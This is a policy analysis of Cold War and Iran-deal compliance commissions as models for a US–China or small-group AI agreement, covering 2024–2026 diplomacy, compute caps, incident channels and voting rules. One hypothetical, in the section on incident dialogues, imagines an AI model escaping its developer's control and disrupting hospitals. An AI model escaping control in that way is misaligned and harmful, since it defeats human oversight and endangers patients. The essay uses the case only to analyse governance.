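# Confidential compliance commissions as a model for a US–China or small-group AI agreement

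## What a compliance commission is, and where US–China talks on AI stand

A compliance commission is a standing body in which the parties to an agreement meet privately to discuss how to carry it out and whether each of them is complying. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create the first one in 1972 to deal with suspected violations, which come up in any agreement between rivals. When one party notices something suspicious, it may be a violation, a permitted activity that looks like one from a distance, or the result of the two sides reading a clause differently. A public accusation would put the other government on the defensive before anyone had established the facts, and it might reveal how the accuser found out, but saying nothing would let a real violation continue.

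A case from 1973 shows how confidential talks can help resolve a suspected violation. American intelligence found silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at Soviet missile bases. If the silos were for intercontinental missiles, they violated a freeze on launchers that the Soviet Union had accepted the year before. American delegates raised the matter in the commission, and their Soviet counterparts answered that the silos would house launch-control equipment. The United States dropped the matter only after further intelligence confirmed this.

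As of December 2026, no AI agreement had a commission of this kind. One could serve a treaty between the United States and China, or a small-club agreement, meaning one among the three to ten or so states that hold most of the capability at issue. Its usefulness would depend on the agreement's terms, and the two governments are still some way from reaching an agreement.

### The four commissions

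The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) served two agreements of May 1972: the ABM Treaty, which restricted defences against ballistic missiles, and the SALT I Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. American and Soviet delegations met in Geneva to work out procedures for dismantling old launchers and discuss each other's suspicions about compliance. They could make proposals but could not issue rulings. The SCC lost its purpose in June 2002, when the United States left the ABM Treaty.

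The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, established the Special Verification Commission. Each country inspected the other's bases and factories under the treaty, so much of the commission's work was practical, such as discussing the X-ray equipment that American inspectors wanted to use at the gate of a Soviet missile plant. In 2016 and 2017 the United States used the commission to accuse Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile. The dispute was still unresolved when the treaty ended in August 2019.

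START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. Its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission dealt with compliance questions, changes to the detailed rules on inspections and data, and how to treat kinds of weapon the drafters had not foreseen. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet missiles, were members alongside the United States and Russia, so the commission is a partial precedent for a body with more than two members.

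New START, in force from February 2011 to February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and created the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). The BCC adjusted inspection procedures and decided how many missile launches the two sides would exchange flight data on each year. It also heard complaints, including Russia's objection that the United States could reverse the changes it had made to remove some bombers and submarine launch tubes from the treaty's count.

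### What an AI agreement could limit or require

Each of these commissions worked from a treaty with definitions and numbers. The delegates could argue about whether a hole in the ground was a launcher because both governments had already agreed to count launchers. An AI agreement would also need things to count, and most of the candidates come from how developers (the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI models) work.

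A developer makes a model in a training run, a computation that lasts weeks or months and adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk, so a model is far easier to move or steal than a missile. The hardware used to train it is harder to move or steal. Compute, the processing power for training and running AI, comes from specialised chips, and the largest developers keep tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centres, buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems.

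The usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip. Roughly,

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training.

If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40 per cent of that in practice, a hundred thousand chips perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and ten thousand need about 290 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government. FLOP is awkward for a commission to check because it is the product of several quantities, only some of which are visible from outside. A satellite photograph can show a data centre, but not how long the chips inside worked on one job.

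An agreement could cap the size of training runs or require each government to give notice of large ones. It could also regulate conduct instead of compute. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, made a proposal to the UN Security Council in September 2026. He proposed that states start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. The Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("US–China AI dialogue: what should be discussed next", 2026) names a different subject, what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement could also cover security for model weights, human control over weapons, and a duty to report serious incidents.

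If an agreement capped training runs, a commission would handle disputes about measurement, similar to earlier arms control disputes about missile launchers. If the agreement instead required testing models before release, the disputes would be about whether the testing was adequate, and arms control offers much less guidance on that.

### US–China talks on AI since 2024

The US and Chinese governments first met to talk about AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and agreed on no project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. American officials called the talks "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and objected to American export controls on AI chips. Accounts differ on what the meeting covered. Brookings'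 *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes it as focused on military applications and mismatched, with American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Tsinghua University, 2026) lists the topics as AI risks and global governance.

Six months later in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific understanding on AI that the two countries have reached, and both describe it in much the same words, but it is still only a principle. Sun regards it as a foundation for further steps but warns that verification problems and a lack of strategic trust stand in the way of anything more detailed on nuclear matters.

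AI returned to the leaders' agenda at the Beijing summit of 14 and 15 May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry spokesperson announced only that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not formally announced even that when Geopolitechs wrote about it. Official statements do not support later reports by some news aggregators that the two leaders signed an AI safety pact at the summit. Trump told Fox News that guardrails had come up and that the two countries might want some, but that it was hard to put them on while competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models out of the hands of non-state actors. Four months later, the headline of *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round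 two* (Stan, 2026) stated that nothing was signed.

Responsibility for the AI talks had by then moved to different officials. Diplomats and security staff had run the Geneva meeting, but after the Beijing summit, analysts at Fudan University, citing Reuters, noted that the two countries' trade negotiators were now mainly coordinating AI. The next talks took place in September 2026, during a round of trade consultations in the United States. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called them the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. The Geneva meeting two years earlier had been held outside that mechanism. Trade teams meet often, which is an advantage. The arrangement also means that AI safety is discussed alongside tariffs and chip exports.

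Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the only written outcomes so far. Earlier that week, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the day of the summit talks, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. But hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI always under human control.

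Each government then published its own list of results. The American list, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), establishes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese list, published in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents". The substance is otherwise the same. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list does not use that term.

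This could matter a good deal in a treaty, though it hardly matters in a press release. "Superintelligence" ordinarily means a system far beyond human ability, so a duty to report incidents with such systems would cover much less than a duty to report incidents with AI. A larger gap, Berkowitz noted, was that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

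Some on the Chinese side had noticed the same gap. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on what the November round should discuss, draws on a conversation with a person involved in the Chinese negotiations. It says the two sides would have to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how soon, and what information it must share. It also asks what should happen when a government fails to report, which is the closest either side's public discussion has come to a compliance commission's work.

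Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ in substance. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, says Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI to always remain under human control. It does not mention military uses. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) says Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. BigGo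 Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's report, says the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but the Chinese account has no equivalent phrase.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on something more concrete, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters story, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes him describing the commitment in three ways. He said in one sentence that it covers "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A drone that picks its own target would break the broadest version but probably not the narrowest. Neither side has explained how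 the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

It is also unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, Caixin still described it as set for that month, and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

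### What is missing

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to exchange views and open a channel, and their leaders have endorsed human control in general terms. They have announced no binding limit on what either may train, release or deploy.

There is no verification either. Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring, which is collecting information on what a party does, from verification, which is using that information to judge whether the party complies. Both governments no doubt monitor each other's AI industries, but they have no agreed obligation against which to judge compliance.

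There is also no body to which either government could take a complaint. The incident channel comes closest, but the two governments have presented it as a means of warning. As of 17 November, they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Opinions differ on how soon this could change. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, argues that binding agreements with real enforcement are probably out of reach for now. Sheehan wants each country to improve safety for its own reasons and use the dialogue to share methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, with any binding deal as a bonus. Sheehan does not want the talks to become a place where China offers safety measures in return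 for chips, and concedes that this approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. Amodei's sequence, by contrast, puts verification second.

The two views may be closer in practice than they look. If the governments turned the incident channel into a duty to notify, even a narrow one, compliance questions would arise almost immediately, such as whether an incident was serious enough to report or whether a notice came too late. A commission could start with those questions, well before anyone agreed to a cap on compute. This is an inference from arms control, though, and neither government has announced such a plan.

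## Choosing the commission's tasks, members and way of deciding

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty lists seven functions for the SCC. Designers of an AI commission could start from the same list, although parts of it fit AI badly. Neither the US nor China has proposed an AI version, so any AI counterpart to these functions is an inference from the 1972 text.

### The seven functions

The list begins with questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) is the declassified record of a hearing with the first two men to lead the American side of the SCC. One of them, Sidney Graybeal, told the senators that both parts of the phrase mattered. A government could ask about something odd without alleging a violation. This task would carry over to an AI agreement almost unchanged, provided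 the agreement contained a rule to ask about. Under a cap on the size of training runs, for example, one government might ask why a developer in the other country did three similar runs in a row, each just below the cap.

The parties were also to volunteer any information that either of them thought necessary to give confidence in compliance. Each state owned its missile silos and could describe them if it chose, but training logs and chip inventories mostly belong to developers, so a government might have to obtain them before it could share them. An AI agreement would probably need to require each government to give itself the domestic legal power to do so.

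The commission also considered unintended interference with national technical means (NTM), which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Soviet delegates complained about shelters over American Minuteman missile silos, which Graybeal considered their only legitimate concern. Of the commission's functions, this one fits AI worst, because a data centre already has a roof and a shelter would hide nothing new. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counts cyber capabilities among NTM. Under this wider definition, a company that fixed a hole in its network could be interfering with the other side's monitoring. The function would make more sense if the parties had installed agreed meters or monitoring software, which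 a routine update might disable by accident.

The commission could also discuss changes in the strategic situation that affected the treaty. This would be a pressing job for AI. The ABM Treaty provided for a review every five years, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the number would fall by a factor of 243 over five years, and an unadjusted cap on compute would no longer restrict much.

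The next task was setting procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling weapons. The SCC's procedures for missile launchers, signed in July 1974, were meant to ensure that bringing a dismantled launcher back into use would take at least as long as building a new one. This approach suits chips, which their owner can scrap or move to a monitored building, better than model weights, because deleting one copy of the weights doesn't show that the others are gone. Working procedures in general would matter far more than procedures for destruction. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, told the senators that the SCC spent the overwhelming part of its time on such questions of implementation and only a small fraction on compliance. An AI commission would face many of these questions, including how to count FLOP when a developer restarts a failed run and when the deadline for reporting an incident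 starts to run.

The last two functions were to consider amendments and further limits on strategic arms. An AI commission would need to discuss amendments, but it is less clear that it should consider further limits. Graybeal wanted the SCC kept apart from the SALT negotiations. He recalled that a dispute over the size of a new Soviet missile, the SS-19, had moved from one to the other because a country that negotiates the same point in two places is likely to "buy the same horse twice". He accepted that the SCC could take on urgent bilateral matters if the main talks stalled. An AI commission could likewise leave new limits to the leaders' dialogue unless that dialogue stalled.

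The SALT II Treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, would also have had the SCC keep an agreed database of each side's weapons. This task suits AI well, and an AI commission could keep an agreed database of large data centres.

### How the SCC met and decided

Each government supplied half of the SCC: a commissioner, an executive secretary, a deputy for each, and as many advisers as it wanted from any of its agencies. The American president appointed the US commissioner and his deputy. Graybeal, the commissioner, was a civilian from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency who had earlier spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missiles and space activities. His deputies were serving generals. The first Soviet commissioner was a general, and his deputy was an ambassador. A senior intelligence officer in the American delegation advised it on what it could say without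 exposing sources.

A memorandum of December 1972 required the Standing Consultative Commission to hold at least two sessions a year, plus extra ones at either commissioner's request. The United States asked for an extra session in early 1975 to discuss compliance, and the Soviet side agreed without difficulty. The commission's regulations had only nine short paragraphs. The commissioners took turns presiding, could set up working groups and could write to each other between sessions, and each side paid its own costs. Besides formal plenaries, the commission held smaller meetings, usually of the commissioners, their deputies and the executive secretaries.

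The regulations contained no voting rule. The SCC had two equal halves and acted only when both agreed. The commissioners had little freedom. Before the Americans raised a compliance question, an interagency group prepared the facts and options, and the president decided. Graybeal gathered from his counterpart's remarks that such questions went to the top leadership in Moscow as well.

An AI commission could copy most of this, but probably not the timetable. A missile silo takes long enough to build that a question about it can wait for the next session, but a two-month training run could start and finish between sessions. So the executive secretaries, or someone like them, would have to be in contact all year.

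### A commission, a dialogue or an agency

A compliance commission needs obligations to oversee, and the United States and China have hardly any on AI. Brookings therefore recommends something looser, a regular exchange between technical experts in which the two sides don't trade concessions. They might agree on red lines later, once they trust each other a little more. Poll results reported in ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* also support modest aims. Veterans of official US–China dialogues rated twelve possible AI topics and gave only two, including nuclear risk, a better than even chance of productive talks.

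The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has worked out what such a dialogue might look like. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (2026), give it four functions:

- developing shared definitions of AI risks and incidents
- exchanging information routinely on risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
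- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The two governments would introduce this structure in phases. Its model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some use in the talks.

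An earlier IAPS version, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, was more cautious. It proposed a voluntary, civilian channel for sharing technical facts about incidents, without discussing who was to blame. The newer version's post-incident review is closer to a commission's work. Suppose a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and disrupted American hospitals, and Beijing said nothing for three days. A review would naturally examine that delay. But as long as notification was voluntary, Beijing would have broken no promise, and the United States could complain only that the silence was discourteous.

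The other end of the range is an agency with its own staff, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. MIRI's draft includes one because the agreement would require more work than diplomats meeting occasionally or a group of visiting experts could do. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, track AI chips and restrict research, with the aim of preventing superintelligence. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, gives day-to-day work to a Coalition Technical Body under a director-general, who serves a four-year term, renewable once. The body's divisions include chip tracking, verification of how chips are used, research controls and technical reviews.

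An Executive Council oversees the technical body and has two initial members, the United States and China. The council appoints and can recall the director-general, and its members fund the organisation. The council's own initiatives need consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the technical body. The director-general can change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Politically, this is still a two-party commission with a professional staff. Article III of the draft also makes the council responsible for approving challenge inspections, which one party requests because it suspects another. On the wording of that article alone, the government under suspicion could refuse approval.

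If the SCC could not agree about a silo, construction went on, but under MIRI's draft a disagreement prevents a training run. Any run above 10^22 FLOP may begin only after American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing. The rule protects against dangerous training, but it also lets either country hold up the other's industry. Governments that see AI as a race would find it very hard to accept, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

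Of the three, a dialogue suits the present situation. A commission becomes worth having once an agreement imposes its first real duty, however narrow. It needs few staff and lets each government decide what to disclose, but it cannot gather information itself. An agency would be worth setting up only if the agreement required routine technical work that neither side would trust the other to do, such as reading meters in data centres.

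If a small-group agreement requires consensus, each new member adds another veto, a problem the Iran nuclear deal's Joint Commission also faced. MIRI's draft deals with this by keeping the council small. The council can invite other parties to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they can't vote.

### What a body without a verdict can do

A body that acts only by agreement cannot find either party in breach unless the accused government agrees. Defenders of the SCC reply that its purpose was to clear up doubts, and that it could do this without such a finding.

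The best evidence for them is a case in which the Soviet Union had broken a rule. SALT I let the Soviets add missiles on submarines if they dismantled older launchers on land, and the SCC's procedures gave them four months for the dismantling. They missed the deadline for about 41 launchers. Before the Americans could raise the matter, the Soviet side admitted the delay, blamed technical problems and promised that no more submarines with replacement missiles would begin sea trials until the work was done. The Soviets eventually got back on schedule. Graybeal called it the only clear violation he knew of. It was a violation of the procedures, and the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets ever exceeded the limit on working launchers. A formal finding of breach would have added little, and the prospect of one might have made the Soviets less likely to admit the delay.

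Buchheim went further, writing that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviet practice had stopped or later information had removed the concern. But both men had run the American side of the commission, and they were testifying while the Senate considered SALT II, when a good record helped the case for the treaty. Several senators were uneasy. John Glenn doubted that an administration that had just campaigned for a treaty would be quick to report violations of it. Edmund Muskie pointed out that the public heard specific accusations in the press but only general assurances in reply.

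The witnesses' own examples also show the limits of the defence. The SS-19 was larger than the United States had wanted to allow, but the only text that ruled it out was a unilateral American statement, and clarification could not turn that into a Soviet promise. Clarification also does little against deliberate cheating, as the long dispute over Russia's cruise missile under the INF Treaty showed.

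Explanations about AI may be harder to check. In the 1973 silo case, American intelligence could eventually confirm the Soviet explanation. But if China said that a cluster of chips had been running existing models rather than training a new one, the United States might have no way to confirm it. A commission would then resolve fewer doubts, unless the agreement also provided for evidence to support such explanations.

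An independent agency could at least publish a finding, and other countries might trust it more than an accusation from Washington or Beijing. However, it could do little to enforce the agreement. The IAEA, for example, can report a state to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto action there. The real sanction against either country is that the other would stop complying, and each government would judge the evidence for itself whichever body the agreement had set up.

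### Which agencies would sit on it

Graybeal and Buchheim had the support of an arms control agency and an established channel to the president. Nobody has an equivalent for AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in Washington and Beijing, where the people who can test advanced models are not the people with the power to make decisions.

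In Washington, most of the testing expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department. It evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary arrangements, and it cannot license models or block releases. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but as an intelligence service it is an awkward partner for talks with China. The Energy Department has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024, and the State Department has an arms control bureau. The Treasury leads the talks because Scott Bessent already ran the trade negotiations, though it has little background in AI and few staff working on it.

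Beijing has a similar spread. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, matches the main bodies to topics:

| Chinese body | Role in AI policy | Topic it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | writes and enforces binding rules; runs registration and testing before release | testing and standards for advanced models |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | economic planner; coordinates AI policy across ministries | AI policy as a whole; possible head of delegation |
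| Ministry of Science and Technology | advises the leadership on science; funds research | where the technology is heading |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | industrial uses and technical standards | applications and industry standards |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | AI diplomacy, coordinated by its arms control department | international rules; alternative head of delegation |

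This division is partly uncertain, because China's leaders never made the NDRC's coordinating role public and Sheehan does not know how well it works. The CAC has direct access to the top of the Communist Party, but it has mostly policed political content and has little experience of technical talks with foreign officials. According to Sheehan, the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack power at home, while the powerful ones tend to have little practice or interest in talking to them. None of the five bodies could answer for the armed forces.

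The 2024 Geneva meeting shows how much the choice of people matters, although analysts disagree about what went wrong. Brookings saw mismatched delegations, but Asia Society argues that generalists ran both. Sheehan says the Chinese team included the Cyberspace Administration of China and the science and industry ministries, while the Americans came from the National Security Council, the State Department and, Sheehan believes, Commerce. The trouble may have been that the foreign ministry, rather than China's technical agencies, led the Chinese delegation.

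Unclear responsibility would cause trouble from the commission's first question. Suppose the American commissioner wanted to know why a data centre in Inner Mongolia was using twice the power its declared chips needed. The foreign ministry could pass the question on, but the NDRC plans computing infrastructure, the CAC registers models and the operator holds the records. No single official is clearly responsible for collecting the answer and vouching for it. China would have as much trouble getting an answer about a site in Texas, because CAISI's voluntary arrangements with developers exist for testing models and give it no power to demand records for a foreign government.

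*US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that the September talks in New York paired Bessent with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Both have the rank to get answers from other agencies, but neither has the time to run a commission. The SCC's pairing of leaders with different backgrounds offers a way round this. Elmgren and Koh suggest an American office with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. Its Chinese counterpart would be the foreign ministry, supported by the CAC. That would put diplomats and technical staff in the same delegation. The delegation would still need the backing of someone like Bessent or He, with authority over the agencies that hold the information.

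Elmgren and Koh would not wait for either government to put its bureaucracy in order, because the risks are growing faster than the institutions. Asia Society hopes the talks will push both governments to do it. A commission would add at least some pressure, since each government would have to name a commissioner, who would need to know whom to contact.

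## Running a commission with more than two parties: the Iran nuclear deal

The closest precedent for a small-club commission is the Joint Commission of the Iran nuclear deal. Iran concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Enriching uranium makes reactor fuel and, if taken far enough, material for bombs. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep a stockpile of no more than 300 kilograms for fifteen years, and the others lifted sanctions in return. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal six days later and set out how UN sanctions would end and how they could return.

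The IAEA inspected Iran's nuclear sites, so the Joint Commission did not have to gather evidence itself. It approved plans, interpreted the deal and heard complaints. Both the deal and the UN Security Council resolution endorsing it contain a clause ruling out their use as a precedent for any other state. An AI agreement could still copy the procedures, but doing so would give it no legal authority.

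### Eight members and their votes

*Annex IV* of the deal sets out the commission's rules. The seven states and the EU had one vote each. The EU's foreign policy chief, the High Representative, served as coordinator, calling meetings and circulating notices. The commission was to meet every quarter. Any member could ask for an extra meeting, and the coordinator had to call it within a week, or within three days if it was urgent. According to the JCPOA Joint Commission chair's statement of December 2017, the commission had met seven times since the deal took effect in January 2016. Deputy foreign ministers or officials of similar rank attended, and an EU official chaired.

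The EU therefore chaired a body in which it also had a vote and interests of its own. The drafters dealt with this only in part, by keeping the coordinator out of decisions on Iran's nuclear purchases.

The commission had more power than the SCC. Iran needed its approval for the final design of a rebuilt reactor at Arak, for testing new types of centrifuge (the machines that enrich uranium) and for any large hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling radioactive material. One of the commission's working groups reviewed purchases. Another, under rules the commission adopted in April 2016, discussed problems with the lifting of sanctions. If Iran thought a remaining sanction was denying it the promised relief, and talks with the government concerned failed, the sanctions group had 30 working days to try to resolve the matter before it could go to the full commission.

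Most decisions needed consensus, as in the SCC, but here any one of eight members could block them. The main exception was access to suspect sites. If the IAEA suspected forbidden activity at a place Iran had not declared, it first asked Iran for an explanation. If the explanation did not resolve the concern, the IAEA could request access, giving its reasons in writing. Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern, and the two sides had 14 days from the request to agree. If they did not, the commission had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by five votes out of eight. Iran then had three days to comply, so the process could take up to 24 days after the request.

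The United States, the three European states and the EU together had five votes, exactly the threshold, so they could prevail even if Iran, Russia and China all objected. After the United States left in 2018, the remaining four would have needed Russia or China. Any small-group AI agreement that uses majority voting should settle in advance how the threshold changes when a member leaves.

The timing would also need to change for AI. A 24-day delay would cover most of a 29-day training run like the one calculated earlier, and the operator could use the time to delete records.

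### Decisions the commission kept private

Under Annex IV, the commission's work was confidential. Members could share it only among themselves and with observers, unless the commission decided otherwise. Purchases came under the UN's confidentiality rules instead.

This secrecy became a political problem within months. David Albright and Andrea Stricker of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, disclosed several private decisions in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (2016). They reported that some of Iran's stocks and facilities would have exceeded the deal's limits on the day it took effect if the commission had not exempted them. The commission had agreed to leave uranium in certain kinds of waste out of the 300-kilogram limit and to let Iran keep operating 19 oversized hot cells. It had also let Iran store surplus heavy water, a reactor material,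 in Oman under Iranian control. The Obama administration had told Congress about the main decisions in confidence.

The legal basis for these decisions varied. The deal expressly allowed the commission to approve larger hot cells, and the JCPOA Joint Commission's decision on hot cells (2016) made its approval subject to continuing IAEA checks. For the uranium, Albright and Stricker found no provision in the deal that exempted material Iran had already produced. The commission interpreted the limit in Iran's favour. An AI commission could face a similar question if a developer were halfway through a large training run when a cap took effect.

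On 23 December 2016 the IAEA published eight of the commission's documents, which the EU had sent it two days earlier with the *Communication Dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016). Iran's foreign ministry posted seven documents the same day, according to IRNA's *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016). In its letter, quoted in VOA's *IAEA Publishes Restricted Documents on Iran Nuclear Activities* (2016), the EU described the documents as merely clarifications. RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016) explains the release as an attempt to dispel suspicions that Iran was cheating. Many other decisions remained unpublished, and the Washington Institute, a think tank, pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether those decisions had held Iran to the deal or granted it further concessions.

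Critics disagreed about how much the exemptions themselves mattered. The Wisconsin Project's *The Real Problem with Iran's Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy* called them minor but warned that the commission could grant more serious ones without the public knowing. Some experts replied that secrecy was routine in implementing arms control agreements. The Institute for Science and International Security's *In Response to Reactions over Our JCPOA Exemptions Paper* responded that the Obama administration had promised the public unprecedented transparency. The critics were probably right about the timing, because the released texts were mostly technical and publishing them in January would likely have done the deal less harm than a leak in September.

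### The procurement channel

The deal allowed Iran to import nuclear equipment and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, but only through a single approved channel. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) on procurement explains how it worked:

1. A company that wanted to sell to Iran applied to its own government. Companies could not apply to the Security Council themselves.
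2. The government sent the Council a proposal that described the goods and named the seller and the buyer. It attached a certificate stating what the goods were for and where the buyer would use them. Iran's atomic energy organisation signed the certificate for nuclear purchases, and its industry ministry signed for the rest.
3. The Council passed the proposal to the EU coordinator, who had one working day to forward it to the Procurement Working Group. If the goods were for nuclear use, the IAEA received a copy.
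4. The members of the group, which were Iran and the six other states, had 20 working days to approve or reject the proposal. Any of them could ask for ten more. If nobody had objected by the end of the extended period, the proposal went forward with a favourable recommendation.
5. A single rejection produced an unfavourable recommendation, unless two members asked within five working days for the full Joint Commission to review the case. The commission then had ten working days and could approve the sale only by consensus.
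6. The recommendation took effect unless the Security Council adopted a resolution against it within five working days.

After delivery, the IAEA had a right of access to the places where Iran used equipment designed for nuclear purposes. The exporting state could also check how dual-use goods were used, on terms it had agreed with Iran, and the Joint Commission could lend experts to help. Reviewers saw much commercial information. In the *Statement on Confidentiality in the Procurement Working Group*, the members promised to protect this information and not to take commercial advantage of it, but the statement contains no penalty for breaking the promise.

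Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, who oversaw the resolution for the Security Council in 2019, gave the Council figures on the channel's results in a progress report, the *Letter dated 16 December 2019 from the Security Council Facilitator* (2019). Vanessa Frazier updated the figures in a later report, the *Letter dated 16 December 2024 from the Security Council Facilitator* (2024).

| Proposals since January 2016 | By December 2019 | By December 2024 |
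|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 44 | 52 |
| Approved | 30 | 37 |
| Not approved | 5 | 5 |
| Withdrawn | 9 | 10 |

Both reports give an average processing time of 50 calendar days. That is about as long as an extended review plus the Council's five working days, so the channel seems to have run on schedule. Only five states had used it, some of which were not parties to the deal.

The channel had little to do after 2019, though the working group kept meeting. The *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025), sent by Evangelos Sekeris, reports 99 meetings, including five in the preceding six months, when the group had no proposals to review. American sanctions, which returned in the months after the US withdrew in May 2018, had probably made most companies unwilling to sell to Iran. The figures also don't show how much Iran bought illegally, since a smuggler would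 not have applied for approval.

### The dispute clock and snapback

Any participant that believed the other side was breaking the deal could start a procedure with fixed deadlines.

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission tries to resolve the complaint | 15 | 15 |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board, or both at once | 15 | 30 |
| Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 | 35 |
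| Security Council votes | 30 | 65 |

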